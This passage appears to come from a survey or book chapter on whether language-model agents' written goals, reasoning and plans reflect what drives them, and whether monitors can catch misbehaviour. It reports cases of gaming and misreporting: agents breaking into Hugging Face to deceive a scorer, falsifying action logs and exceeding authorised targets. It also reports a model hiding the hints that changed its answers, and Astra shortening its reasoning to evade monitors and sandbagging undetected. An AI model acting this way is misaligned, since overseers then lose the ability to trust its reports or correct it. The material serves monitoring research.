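A goal written as a single sentence leaves the model to work out every intermediate step. In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) recommend giving the model a goal graph, which links each goal to the goals that must come first. In the game Minecraft, for example, a diamond axe requires diamonds, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires iron ingots. A language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. When the agent receives a task,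 a program finds the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the agent's context.

The graph greatly improved performance. With Llama 3.2-Vision, agents using it succeeded in 66.1 per cent of attempts at the hardest group of tasks, which involved diamonds, while every comparison method scored zero. With Gemma 3, they succeeded in 31.7 per cent, while the best comparison method reached 11.5 per cent. These results come from one game with unusually clear rules, and they measure task success rather than whether the graph makes an agent's goals easier to identify.

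How tightly the graph controls the agent depends on the scaffold. If the graph is only text in the prompt, the model can ignore it like any other instruction. A stricter scaffold checks each proposed action against the graph and rejects any that come too early. This would stop an agent from trying to mine diamonds without the right pickaxe, but not necessarily from collecting a useless key, since that breaks no rule about order.

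Leung and colleagues regard undetected mistakes about whether a goal is complete as the most dangerous failure. If the model wrongly marks a requirement as met, the record will show an orderly series of completed goals that doesn't match what happened. They recommend requiring evidence from the environment that important goals have been met. In Minecraft, the scaffold could check that the pickaxe is in the agent's inventory before the agent starts the next goal.

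## Are an agent's written reasons and plans the real ones?

An agent's files usually contain reasons and plans as well as a goal, and the case for legibility depends on all of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's mining submarine, for instance, stays interpretable only if the reasons it writes out are the ones that led it to act.

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it states what caused the action. Suppose the purchasing agent buys from an expensive supplier and writes that the cheap one delivers late. It may have chosen the expensive supplier before writing anything, then cited late delivery to justify the choice. Or late delivery may have influenced the choice, but so did a memory entry praising the brand, which the reasoning leaves out. A chatbot that only answers questions can fail in both ways. An agent can also write a plan that is sincere at the time and then not follow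 it, for example by planning to get three quotes but ordering as soon as one arrives.

An agent's written reasoning can be faithful even when it is bad. If an agent misreads a price, writes down the wrong figure and acts on it, the written figure is still the real reason for its action.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two standards of faithfulness for models that drive vehicles. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the action fit the reasoning in recorded runs. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the model to use the reasoning to compute the action. If someone overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the vehicle must turn right, even though the camera image is unchanged. Someone who reads an agent's files can check only behavioural faithfulness, because checking mechanistic faithfulness requires changing the text and running the model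 again.

### Tampering with the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced the tests that most later work uses. Researchers have a model reason to an answer, alter that reasoning, give it back to the model, and check whether its answer changes.

| Change to the reasoning | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after some step and ask for the answer | The model didn't need to write the later steps | The later steps contributed |
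| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignored or corrected that step | The answer depends on that step |
| Paraphrase it | The ordinary meaning is enough | The exact wording may carry hidden information |
| Replace it with filler, such as dots | The model didn't need the content | The content contributed |

For example, a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. If we change 68 to 78 and the model answers 418, it is using the written steps. If it still answers 408, it either corrected the error or didn't use that line.

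*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the filler test to single answers. For reasoning with *N* steps, it makes *N* altered versions, each keeping the steps up to some point and replacing the rest with dots. If the answer stays the same when only the first two steps remain, the test counts the later steps as unfaithful.

That verdict is a little harsh. A model that can finish the multiplication without writing it down will still answer 408 when the lines are missing, even though the lines it originally wrote may describe the calculation accurately. The tests measure whether the model needs the text, which is good evidence about faithfulness but not a direct measure of it.

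Lanham and colleagues found that how much the model's answer depended on its written reasoning varied greatly between tasks. They found little sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Paraphrasing just the first half should have garbled any code running through the text, but the more of the reasoning they paraphrased, the more often the model reached its original answer.

How a developer arranges the reasoning also affects how much the answer depends on it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed the answer most often when the model had split the question into parts and answered each one separately, and least often when it had reasoned in one continuous passage. This supports the legibility view, because scaffolds often divide work in this way, and a call that sees only the written results of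 earlier calls has to rely on them.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) inserted false premises into agents' reasoning. In one case, the agent had to start from the claim that humans aren't changing the climate, yet its final answer was almost identical to the original (similarity score 0.97). The paper concludes that the reasoning was a justification added after the fact. A sceptic would think this case is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would want an agent to recover from a planted falsehood.

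 The same result with a false premise that the model had no way of checking would be more telling.

A model's decision may also be detectable before its reasoning starts. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained linear probes on a reasoning model's activations to detect, before it had written anything, whether it would use a tool. Early detection doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect on the decision, since we can often predict what a careful shopper will buy before the shopper compares prices. So the paper also altered the early signal to see how the reasoning changed. If a model writes reasons for whichever choice the alteration implants, the choice is producing the reasons.

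### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), altered questions to favour one answer, for example by adding a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often switched to the favoured answer and justified it with reasoning that never mentioned the remark.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of this result but gave it little weight. They argued that nobody would give an agent's model biased prompts of this kind, and when they tried similar prompts on GPT-4, it produced neither the wrong answers nor the bad reasoning.

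The second reason has not held up for later models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reused the design. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of honesty. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

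Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, including several released around the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each hint, which always pointed to the same wrong answer. A case counted only if the model switched to that answer. The disclosure rate was then

disclosure = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Across 10,276 switched answers the rate was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more open. The kind of hint made a large difference:

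| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Disclosure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 |

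(The sixth hint moved the favoured answer to the top of the list, and too few models followed it to judge.)

These percentages depend heavily on how disclosure is judged. A second method, which accepted any mention of the hint and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put disclosure for the professor hint at 97.3 per cent. If a model mentions the professor but claims to have reached the answer independently, the second method counts that as disclosure and the first doesn't. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 per cent, is also nearly double the earlier one. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition. The safest conclusion is that every model sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

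A developer can keep the planning prompt neutral, but the scaffold also adds memories, search results and web pages, any of which can bias the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini overlook this when they give their other reason, that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts. The hint about an earlier conversation reads like an entry in an agent's memory, and it has the lowest disclosure rate in the table. A web page can quote a professor or contain hidden tags. When the purchasing agent retrieves the note praising a brand, it is in much the same position as a model that has read a hint.

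The simulator view can explain this pattern. If reasoning is what a certain character would say, it should contain the considerations such a person would write down. People seldom write that they chose an answer because they had chosen it before, but a conscientious assistant would probably mention a stolen answer key. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. But the simulator explanation came after the results, and post-training that rewards models for flagging misconduct would produce the same pattern. Young had expected models to mention subtle hints less often than blatant ones, and the data only partly supported this.

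Which text the scaffold keeps also matters for the legibility view. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning and 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A scaffold that kept only the final message would lose most of the disclosures.

### Tasks that need the reasoning

When a hint gives away the answer, a model can copy that answer without any reasoning and write anything at all before giving it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that such hints therefore prove little about tasks that a model can do only by reasoning in text. If a model has to write out intermediate steps to complete a task, those steps will be readable in its text.

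*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection to the hint test. It takes answers that the test labelled unfaithful and replaces all the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning affected it even though it never mentioned the hint, so the paper counts the reasoning as faithful.

The filler test shows whether the written reasoning influences a choice, but checking whether that reasoning is complete requires something like the hint test. Reasoning can contribute to a choice and still omit something else that contributed. If the purchasing agent weighed delivery times, deleting that passage might change its order, but a reader would still not know that the brand also influenced it.

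METR's argument also applies more strongly to some hidden goals than to others. An agent would probably have to reason in writing to steer a contract through twenty steps while avoiding an auditor, but not to lean towards a familiar brand. Simple preferences like this also last best without a stored plan, so the most durable hidden goals are the easiest to leave out of written reasoning.

Experiments on agents support the claim that reasoning matters when the task requires it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that move log files, some of them locked, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. Without reasoning, the lock had little effect. Qwen3-8B moved the file in 18 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and in 4 when it was locked. Reasoning strengthened the effect. In other pairs, the lock changed once before the decision, and Qwen3-8B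 without reasoning tended to act on the outdated state, moving the file in 17 pairs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked. When the experimenters supplied the reasoning, the action depended strongly on its content.

However, editing only the statements about the lock in the model's own reasoning changed the move in just one pair. So the reasoning as a whole affected the action, but the statements an overseer would look for had almost no effect by themselves. Perhaps the surrounding text already implied a decision.

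*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar transplant in grid worlds. When the experimenters gave an agent the opening of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to act, the action followed the transplanted text. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models call a tool when they correctly judge that they need one. It takes the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly and subtracts the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first.

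Both views can accept these results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would say that the agent acts on its reasons, and a supporter of the simulator view would say the reasons are more text for the predictor to continue. Either way, the transplants show that written reasoning sometimes affects what the agent does.

### From reasons to a decision, and from a decision to an act

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to find where agents' reasoning and actions diverge. Each agent wrote its reasoning, stated a decision on a separate line and then gave the command that the game carried out. The stated decision and the command differed in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

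Wang also used a program to guess the decision from phrases in the free text, and the mismatch rose to between 22 and 26 per cent for Haiku and Flash-Lite. Nearly all of this mismatch came from errors by the program. When a player wrote that calling was possible but raising was better, for example, the program often picked the wrong action. Other reports of unfaithful agents could contain the same error if they infer decisions from prose.

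The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In one set of games, Haiku had to write down its equity (roughly its chance of winning), the pot odds (the price of staying in as a share of the pot), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, but it called, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength".

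Haiku broke its own rule in this way 218 times, about a third of the errors that Wang could classify. In 99.5 per cent of these cases, its decision was more cautious than the rule required, whereas bad arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. When the prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, and the remaining errors were still overwhelmingly cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely made this mistake.

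An overseer could trust Haiku's stated decision and still be wrong about what produced it. Haiku writes down a rule and a remark about marginal strength, but not the general caution that leads it to make such remarks in hand after hand. The trained-goal view predicts errors in a consistent direction. The simulator view can also explain them if the Assistant is a cautious character. Telling Haiku to play as a "tight-aggressive" player hardly changed how often it made the reference move, though that is a crude measure of whether it adopted the role.

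A model's judgement about an action constrains its behaviour less than a decision does. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studied models that can correctly judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. In three open-weight models, the experimenters altered internal activations to push the judgement towards "block". This reliably changed the judgement but affected the preferred action much less than alterations aimed at the action itself. The models still had the information that the action was unsafe, but it didn't determine what they did. This need not contradict Wang's result, because his agents had announced what they were about to do, whereas these models had only assessed an action.

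This is awkward for the legibility view, which assumes the agent acts on its stored beliefs, but it fits the simulator view rather well. A request for a safety judgement and a request for the next command are different contexts, so their most likely continuations need not agree.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

An agent's plan seems easier to check than its reasons, because it can be compared with what the agent does next. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, then gave each plan to an agent in an ordinary loop, which didn't have to follow it. They counted a run as following its plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, however many other actions it took in between.

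Most runs failed this test on household chores, web tasks from the Mind2Web collection and software repairs, where 12 to 45 per cent kept to the plan, depending on the model and the tasks. (The paper's summary gives 22 to 45 per cent, but its detailed results include 12.1 per cent for Gemma-4-26B on software.) On a second set of web tasks, WebArena, 42 to 68 per cent of runs kept to the plan. Agents kept to longer plans much less often. For household chores, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 5 to 21 per cent of plans with six or seven.

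The test counts one skipped step as failure, but skipping a step can be sensible. An agent that planned to search three cupboards should stop if it finds the mug in the first. Careful readers can also disagree about what counts as following a plan, even when the plan is easy to read. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

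Oota and colleagues then wrote scaffolds that enforce the plan, which in the ordinary loop is just another passage in the context. In one of them, the model breaks the task into subgoals and code supplies them in order. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on household chores rose from 48 per cent with an unenforced plan to 84 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that the architecture gives stored text its role. That is largely true of the plan's order here, because a program makes the agent follow the sequence once the model has written it.

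An agent can also fail to follow a plan because it is incompetent. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked every action against an exact hidden model of the task and ignored the agents' explanations. The best set-up solved 78 per cent of solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan in advance, but no set-up exceeded 40 per cent when agents acted step by step.

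That drop is surprising, because acting step by step shouldn't be harder. Given enough steps, an agent could look up the task, write the same complete plan it would have written in advance, carry it out and do at least as well. But the agents changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most failed runs ended with an action that was impossible at that point. They also recognised fewer than 10 per cent of impossible tasks. None of this suggests a hidden goal, so an overseer can't infer one merely because an agent's actions don't lead to its written goal.

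Other departures come from habits the model learned in training. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models repaired software. The scaffold supplied the plan, so the study tested whether the models followed instructions, not whether their own stated plans were sincere. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch.

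They scored each run by the cube root of three fractions multiplied together:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, and order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for an overall score of about 0.63.

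With no plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Someone who read only the plan would have been wrong about the order of work, and could have predicted it better from how the same model behaved with no plan.

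The plan still had an effect. Removing it lowered the success rates of all four models, even DeepSeek-R1, which had followed it least. Repeating it every five steps raised all four rates. But DeepSeek-R1's results with altered plans are poor evidence of how such changes affect an agent, because hundreds of those runs broke down when it produced commands in the wrong format.

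## What can an overseer learn from reading an agent's reasoning?

An overseer can get warning of an action from written reasoning that leaves out some of its causes. If the purchasing agent writes that it will invent a complaint about a rival firm, someone can stop the order without knowing what else influenced the agent. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect a given kind of behaviour from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is incomplete. An overseer needs more than a warning to know the agent's goal, because an agent could have any of several reasons for inventing a complaint.

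### Lanham's three conditions

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed having language models write out their reasoning and supervising them by checking it, an approach she called externalized reasoning oversight. Developers already had a reason to use written reasoning, because prompting models to work step by step had recently improved their results on logic and maths problems. Lanham hoped it would also let people catch a model reasoning towards deception or power before it acted.

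Her first condition was that someone can assess whether the reasoning is authentic. She admitted that her definition was vague, but it had to cover whatever an overseer needs to trust that unacceptable reasoning couldn't go unnoticed. An experimenter can edit the reasoning as well as read it, so she planned the kind of tests she and her colleagues published in 2023. She put her early ideas behind a link that readers had to correct by hand, so that web scrapers wouldn't add them to a model's training data.

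The second condition was that developers can create models whose reasoning is authentic. One way might be to use fewer layers, the successive stages of calculation a network performs for each token. A model with fewer layers has less room to reason internally and should depend more on written reasoning. Another way might be to train a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal state while the model is still reasoning, and to penalise the model when the guess is right. Lanham added that such models would have to be reasonably competitive with ordinary ones.

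The third condition was that people can oversee the reasoning. Automated tools could read it before each action and block the action if they found something unacceptable. Developers could also train the model on people's approval of its reasoning, but Lanham warned that this might teach the model to disguise that reasoning. Meeting the third condition this way can therefore undermine the first two.

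### Three objections

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that an overseer could read everything an AI thinks and still miss the danger. He guessed that more than 99 per cent of the species people drive to extinction die out as a side effect of something else, such as clearing a forest. An AI carrying out a large project might harm people in the same way, without thinking about them. The overseer alone would then have to predict the consequences of a complicated plan. Telling the AI to consider whether its plan kills people would address that harm, but not the many others that nobody would think to ask about.

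Lanham replied that her proposal addressed only one kind of failure, in which the reasoning itself is unacceptable. She also suggested using many different models to look for harmful side effects, and having them reason in text too, to make it harder for them to collude. Wentworth answered that asking an AI which questions to ask amounts to asking it what to do, and that we could trust its answer only if we had already solved alignment for that AI.

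His objection is compatible with the claim that goals are legible. The AI in his example may have exactly the goal written in its file, and reading its reasoning would confirm this. The overseer would know what the AI was trying to do, but not what would happen as a result.

A second objection was that many decisions are easier to make than to justify. An experienced buyer may distrust a supplier without being able to explain why, and a model that had to justify every choice in writing couldn't use such hunches. Another participant agreed that this was the main concern, but hoped that AI could transform the economy through fields like mathematics and programming alone, where reasoning is easier to put into words. The objection matters for hidden goals because a trained preference, like the buyer's hunch, may guide decisions without written reasons.

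The last objection was that assessing authenticity may be as hard as understanding the network. You would have to know what happened inside the model to know that the text contains all the relevant reasoning. People also rationalise decisions in private, so a model might do so even in reasoning that it doesn't expect anyone to read. Lanham replied that good tests should detect reasoning that didn't contribute to the conclusion. Even without such tests, splitting the reasoning between several calls might prevent long chains of rationalisation. This reply addresses the worry about written reasons that don't affect the conclusion, but it helps less with missing reasons, because an experimenter can edit only what the model has written.

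### What a transformer has to write down

Three years later, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave two reasons to expect written reasoning to be informative. The first, which METR also gave, is that models need it for hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information upwards through a stack of layers to produce each token. A result from a high layer can't return to a lower one unless the model turns it into a token and reads it back. This limits how many steps of a calculation can depend on earlier steps:

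without written reasoning: at most about *L* steps

with *T* tokens of reasoning: at most about *L* × *T* steps

Here *L* is the number of layers. A model with 100 layers can perform about 100 dependent steps before it answers, or up to 100,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens. If a task needs more than 100 dependent steps, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do.

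The second reason is that models tend to write down their intentions even when they don't have to. Models about to cheat have written "Let's hack", and a model that followed commands hidden in a web page wrote that it was transferring money because of the website's instructions. Developers usually reward reasoning models for the result without grading the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

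Korbak and colleagues don't know how much each reason has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. They also warn that the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need very little reasoning.

The first reason covers only information that the model has to carry forward, so it supports a claim about complex plans. An agent steering a contract towards a favoured firm may have to write down quotes and dates, but not its preference for the firm. A chess player could fill a page with possible moves without writing "I want to win". An overseer could still infer the goal from the plan, but several goals might explain the same plan.

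A claim about goals depends mainly on the second reason, the model's tendency to state its intentions. The transformer's limits don't guarantee that tendency, and training can weaken it.

### The Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

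OpenAI had given each agent a target program and told it to exploit one specified weakness. To prove success, the agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited in the specified way, but the instructions didn't mention this.

The agents had already found a way to work out their flags without completing the task. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag without completing the task. They hoped Hugging Face's data would reveal how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never set up such a check, and that the scorer would have accepted the flags the agents already had. The agents' behaviour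 is hard to explain without this false belief, which an overseer could find only in their reasoning. Someone who saw only their actions would probably have concluded that they were stealing the answers.

METR and Redwood Research had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
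|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other runs.

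The agents were assigned to exploit a program in one particular way, but in their reasoning they aimed to make the scorer record a pass. Many knew that the two goals differed. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, though cooperation wasn't part of their assignment.

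An overseer who had read only the prompts would therefore have been wrong about what these agents were pursuing, and reading their reasoning would have corrected the mistake. The agents wrote the goal down repeatedly, so it wasn't hidden, but the transcripts don't show where it came from. Reward training could have produced a general tendency to seek passing scores, or the model could have been playing a hacker who treats the test as something to beat. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators couldn't try the main model in other circumstances because OpenAI had deactivated it.

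The agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain false entries, which all appear to be small trials. The agents made little effort to alter their reasoning, though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen the reasoning too. METR suggests they may have learned that they didn't need to, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning, but it also offers other explanations.

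METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators. The investigators didn't check the motive labels in detail, and they found the two leading motives hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other runs to learn about the scorer.

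### How researchers measure monitorability

To measure monitorability, researchers collect runs in which a model misbehaves and give them to a monitor, usually another language model. The main score is

recall = misbehaving runs that the monitor flags / all misbehaving runs

A monitor that flagged every run would have perfect recall, so false alarms matter too. But as Korbak and colleagues point out, a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to have the model try again.

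OpenAI published a set of 13 such evaluations in late 2025. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, the study found leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) reported that models often failed to keep information out of their reasoning even when researchers told them to.

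An overseer most needs to read an agent's reasoning when judging its motives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares a monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, one that reads the prompt and the actions, and a full-context monitor that reads everything. Actions alone are usually enough to reveal something highly destructive. They are less useful for detecting sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, because it can look just like a lack of ability.

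OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour. The Stack quotes the system card as saying that full-context monitoring also works significantly less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths. Letting the monitor see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did not make up for the loss.

Both reasons Korbak and colleagues gave have weakened. Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may take a person about ten times as long. Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Forkast reports a controllability score of 60.9 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol, and calls this an improvement, but OpenAI calls it undesirable because a model that controls its reasoning can keep evidence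 out of it. In one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor sometimes led it to shorten its reasoning enough to escape detection. When researchers asked it to sandbag, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has also seen no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. But a model that can sandbag undetected could also deliberately fail a test of its ability to hide messages, which makes this finding less reassuring. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra did this.

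Astra also seems to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or less revealing reasoning. The published examples involve visible actions, such as using a secret credential without permission, so better behaviour probably explains at least part of the difference. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded runs in which either model wrote about being in a test, but this would miss runs in which a model recognised the test without writing about it.

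Even a candid remark can be hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security tasks and examined a group of runs in which it was especially likely to exceed its instructions. Astra considered the limits of the task in all of these runs, but often went beyond them anyway. It also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake than if it would also call a real target fake.

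### Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable

If developers penalise the purchasing agent whenever its reasoning mentions a brand preference, the agent can avoid the penalty by losing the preference or by keeping it without mentioning it. Both earn the same reward, so training can reinforce either. The second outcome is worse than having no penalty, because the agent still favours the brand and the overseer has lost the evidence. In his talk, Korbak cited work by Bowen Baker of OpenAI suggesting that using a monitor's verdict as a reward in training makes the model harder to monitor.

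Developers can also apply this pressure without meaning to. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may affect the reasoning too. People who rate answers may be influenced by reasoning they can see. Rewarding brevity could remove important steps from the reasoning. And if developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, the misbehaviour that remains may be the kind the monitor misses.

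Leaving the reasoning ungraded has a different risk, because nothing keeps it in readable English if training rewards only correct results. Models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, according to Korbak, though it was unclear in late 2025 how much this hampered monitoring.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. Even so, Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. If OpenAI is right about the training, refusing to grade the reasoning isn't enough to keep it informative. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but has found that the increase correlates with Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning.

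Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably accept slightly less monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment, so they don't want developers to rule out grading reasoning. They make no recommendation on whether to show reasoning to users. Users might report problems, but public scrutiny might push developers to train the reasoning to look safe.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

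The limit of about *L* steps applies to ordinary transformers. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With *k* passes, the limit rises to about *L* × *k*, so a model with 100 layers and four passes could perform about 400 dependent steps before writing anything. Other designs could let a model reason entirely in lists of numbers, which some researchers call "neuralese", and write only its conclusion. Overseers would then have no reasoning to read, even for a complex plan.

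Astra uses looped transformers (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might take the method further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Forkast blames this design for making Astra's reasoning less legible. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design didn't cause the rise in controllability, but that leaves open whether it contributed to Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

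Some researchers are trying to move more of the reasoning into text, as Lanham's second condition requires. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia let a small model skip its remaining layers when the next token is easy to predict, which leaves it less spare computation for hidden reasoning. At a moderate setting, the model stopped early on 47 per cent of tokens and skipped 6.4 per cent of its layers overall, while the coherence of its writing fell from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. A more aggressive setting skipped 22.4 per cent but reduced coherence to 1.1. They haven't yet shown that the model makes up for the skipped computation with real reasoning in the text, and they acknowledge that it might learn to write filler instead.

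Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. As Gizmodo noted, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers were among their co-authors. OpenAI published Astra's results and now monitors all of the model's tool use, internally and for customers. It is also studying how to reverse the rise in controllability, monitor internal activations, and encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to disguise it. Its safety overview calls for auditing methods that don't rely solely on written reasoning.

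OpenAI warns that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It released Astra despite the decline because its alignment tests suggested that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol. But OpenAI relies partly on Astra's written reasoning to judge whether Astra behaved well in those tests only because it recognised them as tests.

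## Can a model have goals that appear in no text?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their goal in their reasoning, so anyone who read it could find the goal. A goal might also shape an agent's actions without the agent writing it down. Researchers can test whether this is possible by training a goal into a model and asking other people to discover it.

### A model that pleased its graders

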